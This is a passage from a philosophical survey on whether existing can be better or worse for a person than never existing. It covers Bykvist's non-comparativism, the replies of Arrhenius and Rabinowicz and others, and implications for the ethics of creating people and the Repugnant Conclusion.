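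Bykvist responds by asking whether a state could make things better for you, rather than whether it would keep its comparative value for you if it obtained. He argues that Broome's critics misunderstand what it means for an abstract state to have value. Drawing on Sven Danielsson, he treats states as possible value-makers, so that a state is good for you if the world could be good for you, at least to some extent, by exemplifying that state. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote his claim that such states "could rate the universe a plus for you".

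We can now restate Broome's argument. Suppose that never existing is worse for Ann than her happy life. Then never existing could make things worse for her. But that would require a possible world in which she never exists and things are worse for her, and there is no such world. So never existing is not worse for Ann and, by Converse, existing is not better for her.

This version avoids the problem with invariance. Ann's happy life can make things good for her because there are possible worlds in which she leads it, even though the life would not be good for her in a world without her. The word "could" also helps with states that can obtain whether or not she exists. For example, it is true that Ann has no toothache both when her teeth are healthy and when she never exists. The absence of a toothache can still be better for her than a toothache, because there are worlds in which she exists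 and it spares her the pain.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could insist that never existing is worse for Ann even though it could not make things worse for her. They would then have to reject the idea that a state's value for a person lies in what it could do for her if it obtained. They seem willing to do so, because they think abstract states can themselves be valuable.

They come to this by way of an objection from Carlson. The mere existence of the abstract state that Ann is happy does nothing for her, so perhaps only the *obtaining* of a state can be better for someone. But Ann's existence and her non-existence cannot both obtain, so there are never two obtainings to compare. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this is true of any two incompatible states. Ann cannot both get a job and not get it, yet one may well be better for her than the other. They conclude that we should compare the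 states themselves, and add that a state contributes value to the actual world only if it obtains. They find support in the fitting-attitudes analysis of value, on which a thing is valuable if it is fitting to favour it. It can be fitting to desire a state, or to contemplate it with pleasure, even if it does not obtain. (Noah Lemos, whom they cite for this point, took it as a sign that something might be wrong with the analysis.)

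Bykvist takes abstract states to be the bearers of value, so the reply doesn't work against him, only against someone who thinks that only the obtainings of states have value. The dispute is about what the value of abstract states consists in. We can compare Ann's getting the job with her not getting it by asking how things would go for her in each case, which doesn't require two obtainings to exist together.

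Arrhenius and Rabinowicz themselves describe a similar option, which is to compare how good one state would be for Ann if it obtained with how good the other would be if it obtained. These degrees of goodness are abstract, so they can exist together. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz concede that this would solve the general problem and would lead to non-comparativism, because Ann's non-existence would have no degree of value for her if it obtained. They object that the option explains "better" in terms of "good", while many philosophers think that we arrive at degrees of goodness by making comparisons. That may be right, but it gives comparativism little support, since Broome, whom they cite for the priority of betterness, rejects comparativism without appealing to degrees.

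### Rejecting the claim that nothing has value for the non-existent

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve keep both Converse and Accessibility. They also agree that someone who never exists has no level of well-being, so, unlike Roberts, they do not put her at zero. They instead deny line 4, holding that one thing can be better or worse for a person than another as long as she exists in at least one of the situations under consideration, actual or counterfactual.

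To explain how existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distinguish persons as concrete objects from persons as they figure in ordinary discourse. When we discuss what would have happened if Vincent van Gogh had had a fourth sister instead of his brother Theo, they say, we are talking about a set of possible descriptions that share one identity across all the situations we want to describe. The person may never exist in some of these situations. Someone evaluating the situations can still rank them for the person's sake if she knows how well the person's life goes wherever the person exists. She has to decide which level of well-being is equivalent to never existing, but she doesn't have to assign any well-being to never existing itself. A life above that level is better for the person than never existing, and a life below it is worse.

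Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this gives them an advantage over Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. Suppose that P does not yet exist and would have an awful life if we created him. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz hold that we ought to prefer, for P's sake, that he never exist, and they suggest that this is what it means for never existing to be better for him. So while the decision is open, never existing is apparently better for P. Once we have irrevocably decided not to create him, it is no longer better for him, because there is no P. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve find it very peculiar that never existing would stop being better for P once we have made sure of it.

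Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could answer that nothing changes over time. If P never exists, then at no time, before or after the decision, is there anyone for whom never existing is better. But then they cannot say, while we are still deciding, that never existing is better for P unless they already know that we will create him. This makes the comparison awkward to use in deciding, and it can also make moral verdicts depend on what we do. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore face a dilemma: they must either refuse to rank the two outcomes for P's sake or deny that such a ranking means that one outcome is better or worse for him.

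Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve avoid the dilemma, but their account of persons is hard to accept. They say that for this kind of ranking it does not matter whether the person is purely fictional. We can rank stories for the sake of a character, but that does not make anything worse for the character. They also find it no more mysterious to say that it is worse for Nelson's hypothetical son not to have been born than to say that it is worse for Pope Francis not to have married. But the son, unlike Pope Francis, never existed to miss out on anything. Bykvist can accept that evaluators rank possible worlds in this way and still deny that the ranking reflects anyone's gain or loss.

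David Lewis's modal realism offers a more literal way to reject line 4. Lewis holds that other possible worlds are as real as ours and that the people in them are just as concrete. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz observe that Broome's argument would then fail, because an Ann who never existed here would still be a real person in some other world. But actualists cannot accept modal realism, and it is a large metaphysical commitment to make in order to compare existing with never existing.

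### Whether the argument proves too much

In *Comparing existence and non-existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2021) object to what they call the Metaphysical Argument, the attempt to derive non-comparativism from the fact that merely possible people do not exist. They think it proves too much, because it would imply that no possible world is better than any other for anyone.

Suppose that Ann could live for 80 years or for 60, that the longer life would be better for her, and that such comparisons never depend on which world is actual. Then the longer life is better for Ann than the shorter one even in a third world, where she never exists. But nothing is better for Ann in that world. So the longer life is not better for her, and the same goes for any two lives of anyone who might not have existed. One could deny that the comparisons hold whichever world is actual, but then it is contingent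 whether one world is better for Ann than another. In the published version, *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022), Greaves and Cusbert conclude that the Metaphysical Argument cannot establish that existing is never better for a person than not existing.

Bykvist's argument does not have this result. Accessibility extends a comparison only to situations in which one of the compared states obtains. Ann exists whether she lives for 80 years or for 60, so Accessibility never requires the comparison to hold in a world without her. His 2015 version also avoids the result, since it requires only that living for 80 years could make things better for Ann than living for 60, and it could. Bykvist also accepts that the value of things for people can be contingent, as he must once he rejects invariance.

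The charge does limit what Bykvist can say against Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. If even "80 years is better for Ann than 60" fails to hold in a world without Ann, then he cannot object to their view on the ground that some comparisons fail to hold when the person doesn't exist. He has to rely on the claim that a comparative benefit involves a gain and a comparative harm a loss. Actualism alone will not persuade someone who doubts this claim about benefits and harms.

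Greaves and Cusbert suggest analyzing "better for" as a relation between two possible lives, rather than between two states and a person. A possible life is a way things might go for a given person. An 80-year life for Ann can then be better than a 60-year one whether or not she exists. The analysis neither requires comparativism nor rules it out. Whether comparativism holds seems to depend on whether never existing is one of the ways things might go for Ann.

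Bykvist could accept part of this, since he already counts whole possible lives among the states that have value for people. He would have to give up the idea that "better for Ann" expresses a relation to Ann, and with it his simple explanation of why whatever is good for Ann is good for someone. But he could keep his conclusion by saying that never existing is a way for things to go without Ann, and so not a way for things to go for her. A comparativist who wants to count never existing as a blank life would have to say where that life ranks among Ann's other possible lives, and the arguments that Holtug, Roberts and Feit give for placing it at zero do not help the comparativist.

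## Reasons to create people and the value of future lives

If Nora's life would be wretched, it seems natural to hope, for her sake, that nobody creates her. In conversation with Bykvist, Rabinowicz used this thought to defend comparativism. In his argument, Nora has a guardian angel who cares only about her. The angel would surely prefer that she never exist. If someone who cares only about Nora prefers this for her sake, never existing seems to be better for her than existing.

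### The guardian angel and the vaccine

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use the angel both as a criterion and as an analysis. As a criterion, it helps us find out what is better for Nora, because we can put ourselves in the angel's position and ask what we would prefer. As an analysis, it explains what "better for" means: one outcome is better for a person than another if and only if one ought to prefer it for her sake. They had already relied on this kind of analysis in 2010.

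The analysis is difficult to defend because of the phrase "for her sake". If it means "out of concern only for what is better for her", the analysis is circular. If it means something else, the analysis may give the wrong results. Suppose that feeling sorrow at other people's suffering makes someone a better person. Her friends might then want her to feel it for her own sake, but it is far from obvious that the sorrow is good for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that it may be best to accept the circularity, since a circular analysis can still show how our concepts fit together. Even if it can, it will not persuade anyone who doubts that never existing can be better for Nora. Bykvist (2009) argues more generally, in *No good fit*, that a non-circular analysis of value in terms of fitting attitudes is unlikely to succeed.

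In his 2007 paper, Bykvist accepts that the angel would have this preference but explains it differently. The angel cares about absolute harms as well as comparative ones, so it will disfavour a life that is bad for Nora. It will also want to prevent the bad things in that life, and sometimes the only way to prevent them is for Nora never to exist. Her non-existence then has preventive value, like that of a vaccine, which is usually good because it prevents an illness rather than in itself or because of what it produces. So someone whose life is hell can sensibly wish she had never existed without believing she would have been better off.

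Bykvist even allows that never existing can be "preventively better" than existing. One state is preventively better than another in some respect if it prevents something bad that the other does not, or if the other prevents something good that it does not. Most lives contain both good and bad things, so for most people never existing would be preventively better in one respect and preventively worse in another. The angel would have to weigh these against each other. But nobody can enjoy this kind of preventive betterness, so the comparison with a vaccine fails. Unlike a vaccinated child, who exists to enjoy good health, Nora would not exist to be spared anything.

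Bykvist concludes that he and Rabinowicz agree more than they disagree. They agree that nothing has value for people who do not exist, that creating people never makes them better or worse off, and that the angel would prefer Nora's non-existence. They disagree about whether to call this preference a judgement about what is "better for" her. This matters, even though it can look like a dispute only about wording, because many moral principles use the words "better for" and "worse for", and the answer affects whether those principles cover Nora's case.

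### Verdicts that shift with the choice

Bykvist considers two principles about avoiding harm:

- If an act's outcome is worse for someone, and better for no one, than the outcome of any alternative, then the act is wrong, other things being equal.
- If an act's outcome is not worse for anyone than the outcome of any alternative, then the act is not wrong, other things being equal.

These principles are a problem for comparativists who reject Accessibility and say that never existing is better for Nora only if she exists. Suppose an agent can either create Nora or not, and his choice affects nobody else.

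| | The agent creates Nora | The agent does not create Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Is existing worse for Nora than never existing? | Yes | No, because there is no Nora |
| Is creating Nora wrong? | Yes, by the first principle | No, by the second principle |

So whether it is wrong to create Nora depends on whether the agent creates her. This violates Normative Invariance, the principle that an action's moral status does not depend on whether anyone performs it. (The principle and its name come from Rabinowicz himself.)

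Bykvist objects that we cannot use such a theory to decide what to do. The agent would have to know whether he will create Nora before he could work out whether creating her is wrong. But if he believes that he will create her, he has nothing left to decide, and if he believes that he won't, creating her is no longer a serious possibility for him. He can deliberate again if he gives up the belief, but not while he holds it.

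This may overstate the problem. The agent can reason that he will have acted wrongly if he creates Nora and won't have if he doesn't, which seems to be all the guidance he needs. But this reasoning does not help him in Bykvist's next example, in which he must create either Nora or Tommy, and either of them would be miserable. If he creates Nora, existing is worse for her than never existing, and the outcome cannot be better for Tommy, who does not exist. Creating Nora is therefore wrong, and creating Tommy would have been right. If he creates Tommy, the verdicts are reversed. Whichever act he performs, the other would have been right, so even a perfectly rational and well-motivated agent could not comply with this theory.

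Verdicts also shift for happy people. If the agent creates Ann and she has a good life, never existing is worse for her, so it would have been wrong not to create her. If he doesn't create her, nobody is worse off and he has done nothing wrong, so he would have a duty to create Ann that he could never violate.

Bykvist grants that comparativists can avoid these problems by revising the principles. Holtug and Ryberg suggest a theory that gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism on which we should bring about the outcome with the best balance of good and bad states. Its verdicts do not change with what the agent does, because the amount of good and bad in each outcome stays the same. But this theory needs only absolute benefits and harms, so Bykvist asks why anyone would still need to claim that existing can be better or worse for someone. He would rather restrict the two principles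 to choices that do not affect who exists.

Comparativists could instead use comparative value by asking whether an outcome *would* be worse for anyone who would exist in at least one of the two outcomes. Creating Nora is then wrong whether or not the agent creates her. In the choice between Nora and Tommy, each outcome would be worse for one of them and better for the other, so neither act is wrong under the first principle. But this approach also implies that not creating Ann is wrong, other things being equal, which many people will find hard to accept.

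### Reasons without comparative benefits

Non-comparativists need their own account of why we should not create Nora, and perhaps of why we have some reason to create Ann. The obvious answer is that Nora's life would be bad for her and Ann's would be good for her. In *Inclusive Ethics*, Persson raises two objections to reasons of this kind.

His first objection is that the reason disappears if we do not act on it. Suppose you can either create Ann with a good life or benefit Ben, who exists anyway. If you create Ann, you may have done what most benefits the beings who count morally. But if you benefit Ben, you have also done this, because Ann never exists and so does not count, and you have therefore not acted against any reason.

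Bykvist and Campbell reply that Persson assumes you have a reason to give someone an absolute benefit only if that person actually exists or will exist. On their own proposal, the fact that an act would lead to someone having a good life is itself a reason to perform it. This reason passes the test that caused trouble for the comparativists, because even if you choose to help Ben, it is still true that someone would have had a good life if you had created Ann. The reason also doesn't require a merely possible Ann, since the fact concerns what would happen if you acted. The same goes for bad lives. When the agent must choose between creating Nora and creating Tommy, he has a reason against creating each of them, whichever he creates.

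Persson also objects that an absolute benefit may prevent a greater one. Giving someone a small pleasure is good for her in the absolute sense, but if it prevents her from having a much greater pleasure, we may have no reason, as far as she is concerned, to give it to her. Persson concludes that we must always check whether an act benefits someone comparatively.

Bykvist and Campbell agree that there is no reason to give someone a small pleasure rather than a greater one. But there can still be a reason to give her the small pleasure rather than none. Likewise, there can be a reason to create someone with a good life rather than not create her. Persson could answer that a person who gets the small pleasure rather than none is better off for it, so this reason might be comparative too. The pleasure case therefore does not refute Persson, but he has not shown that all such reasons must be comparative.

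### Weighing the two kinds of benefit

Bykvist (2007) left open how much absolute benefits matter compared with the gains and losses of people who exist anyway. He noted only that those who want to distinguish late abortion from contraception will have to give absolute benefits a different weight from these gains and losses. Harney (2025) takes up the problem in *The Dual Reason-Giving Force of Welfare*, assuming non-comparativism and defending a "Dual View", on which we have reasons to make people well off and separate reasons to make them better off.

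To see why we might want both, suppose we can choose between two outcomes. In one, Ali has a well-being of 100 and Bel has 50. In the other, Ali has 50 and Cam has 100, and Bel never exists. Each outcome contains one life at 100 and one at 50, so absolute well-being gives us no reason to prefer either. But Ali loses 50 in the second outcome, while nobody loses in the first. On the Dual View, this loss is a reason to choose the first.

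The two kinds of reasons are difficult to combine. Harney first considers adding up the absolute reasons and the comparative reasons separately, then combining the totals. Suppose we can create Ali with a life at 10, Bel with a life at −1,000, or Bel with a life at −10. Bel's life at −10 is 990 better for her than her other possible life. If this gain counts in favour of creating her, we may have more reason to create Bel with a bad life than Ali with a good one, which is absurd.

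We could instead combine the reasons for each person first, and let gains and losses weaken but never outweigh the reasons that come from how good or bad the person's life is. This avoids the absurd result but makes the theory hypersensitive, because a tiny difference in well-being can make a very large moral difference. Suppose Ali could have had an excellent life. If his actual well-being is 1, the loss can only weaken our reason to create him, but if it is −1, the same loss adds its full weight to our reason against creating him.

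Harney settles on a version in which losses provide reasons but gains do not, so Bel's gain no longer counts in favour of giving her a bad life. This version still implies that if Ali could have had a life at 1,000, creating him with a life at 10 may be worse than creating Bel with a life at −10. Harney accepts this. The result is uncomfortable, but it only concerns which of two inferior options is worse, since the agent should give Ali the life at 1,000.

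### Ranking whole futures

We can also ask which futures are better, apart from what anyone has reason to do. In the "Future Bliss or Hell" case, two futures are equally good for everyone alive now. In one, all future people have excellent lives. In the other, the same number of different people have hellish lives. The blissful future is clearly better. But if, as non-comparativists hold, existing is never better or worse for anyone than never existing, the blissful future is not better *for* anyone. According to the person-affecting restriction, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, so the restriction implies that the blissful future is not better. Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, concludes that non-comparativists have to give up the restriction. Broome and Parfit reject it.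 Non-comparativists can say instead that the blissful future is better because it contains lives that are good for people rather than lives that are bad for them.

Comparativists can keep the restriction if they modify it. Suppose the hellish future contains extra people and the other future contains nobody new. If the hellish future never comes about, those extra people never exist, so there is nobody for whom its absence is better. Holtug therefore requires only that the better outcome *would* be better for someone who would exist in at least one of the two outcomes. This version still rules out some views, such as average utilitarianism, on which adding happy people can make an outcome worse by lowering average well-being.

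Comparativism also makes it harder to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. According to this conclusion, for any population in which everyone has a very high quality of life, some population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better. The following numbers illustrate the argument that Arrhenius gives:

| Outcome | The same ten people | Another thousand people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
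| A | 100 each | Never exist | 1,000 |
| B | 101 each | 1 each | 2,010 |
| C | 3 each | 3 each | 3,030 |

1. B is better than A for the original ten, who each gain 1. If comparativism is true, B is also better for the other thousand, since their lives are slightly good.
2. If one outcome would be better than another for everyone who would exist in either, it is better. Arrhenius calls this principle Subjunctive Weak Pareto. So B is better than A.
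3. C has the same people as B, but everyone is equally well off, and a thousand people gain while only ten lose. So C is at least as good as B.
4. If C is at least as good as B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.

The third step requires only a weak preference for equality. It assumes that the gains of the badly off make up for the losses of the best off if enough badly off people gain. Someone who thinks a thousand is too few can use a larger number.

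Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that this result may be an argument for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, or a reason to be cautious about Subjunctive Weak Pareto. Arrhenius, writing alone, sees no good way for comparativists to undermine that principle. One could say that existing is better for a person only if their life is more than barely good, so that B is not better than A for the thousand. But combined with the repaired restriction, this implies that one population of people with barely good lives may not be better than another even if everyone in it is better off.

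Non-comparativists can reject the first step, because B is not better than A for people who do not exist in A. But they still reach the conclusion that C is better than A if they rank outcomes by adding up absolute well-being, because C has the higher total.

The restriction also does not help anyone avoid it. If A is at least as good as any population of people with barely good lives, then it is at least as good as 1,010 people at 4, which is better than C. Since C is at least as good as B, A must be better than B. But A would not be better than B for anybody, whether or not comparativism is true, so even the repaired restriction implies that A cannot be better than B.

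### An asymmetric view and a challenge from death

Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explores a view between the two positions. On this view, a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is neither better nor worse for them than never existing, nor equally good. This would explain why creating Nora harms her without implying that we have reason to create Ann for her sake. It would also block the first step of the argument above.

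The explanation appeals to conditional desires, such as wanting to scratch your nose if it itches. An itch you can't scratch is worse than no itch, but one you can scratch need not be any better. Nebel suggests that everything good for a person is good for her only on conditions that require her to exist. If she never exists, she meets none of these conditions, so never existing is better than a life full of frustrated goods but no worse than a life full of satisfied ones.

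Nebel responds to the objection that even a happy life contains some frustration, which makes it worse than never existing in some ways and better in none. This seems to imply that we should not have children. Nebel replies that the inference fails when some things are incommensurable, because three options can then form a circle in which each is better than the next in some respect and worse in none. The inference would make each option worse overall than the one before it, which is impossible in a circle. This reply is fair, but Nebel does not offer a complete theory that avoids the objection. Nebel also sets aside Broome's argument against comparing existence with non-existence. If Bykvist's version of that argument works, a bad life cannot be worse for someone than never existing.

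In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer argues against non-comparativism. Suppose that being a person depends on having enough of some property that comes in degrees, such as a psychological capacity. In one case, a thing has barely enough of it to be a person, Lucy, and something destroys her after a second. She would otherwise have had 80 good years, so her death is very bad for her. In the other case, something destroys the thing when it has very slightly too little of the property, so Lucy never exists. Non-comparativists must say that the second outcome is not worse for anyone. But the two cases hardly differ, and we can make Lucy's loss in the first as large as we like by imagining that she would have lived 1,080 years or more.

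The argument also applies to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, since they agree that nothing can be worse for Lucy in the second case, where she never exists. Pummer is drawn to the idea that she exists there as a merely possible person, an idea Bykvist rejects. A non-comparativist could instead deny that death is so bad for someone who has lived for only a second, or that its badness can grow without limit.

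She could also point out that in both cases someone would have had 80 good years if nothing had destroyed the thing. On Bykvist and Campbell's account, this gives us a reason to prevent the destruction in either case. How much this reduces the moral difference between the cases depends on how much weight she gives to Lucy's loss, beyond the good life Lucy would have had. If she gives it more weight, perhaps because she wants to put existing people before possible ones, she has to take Pummer's objection more seriously.
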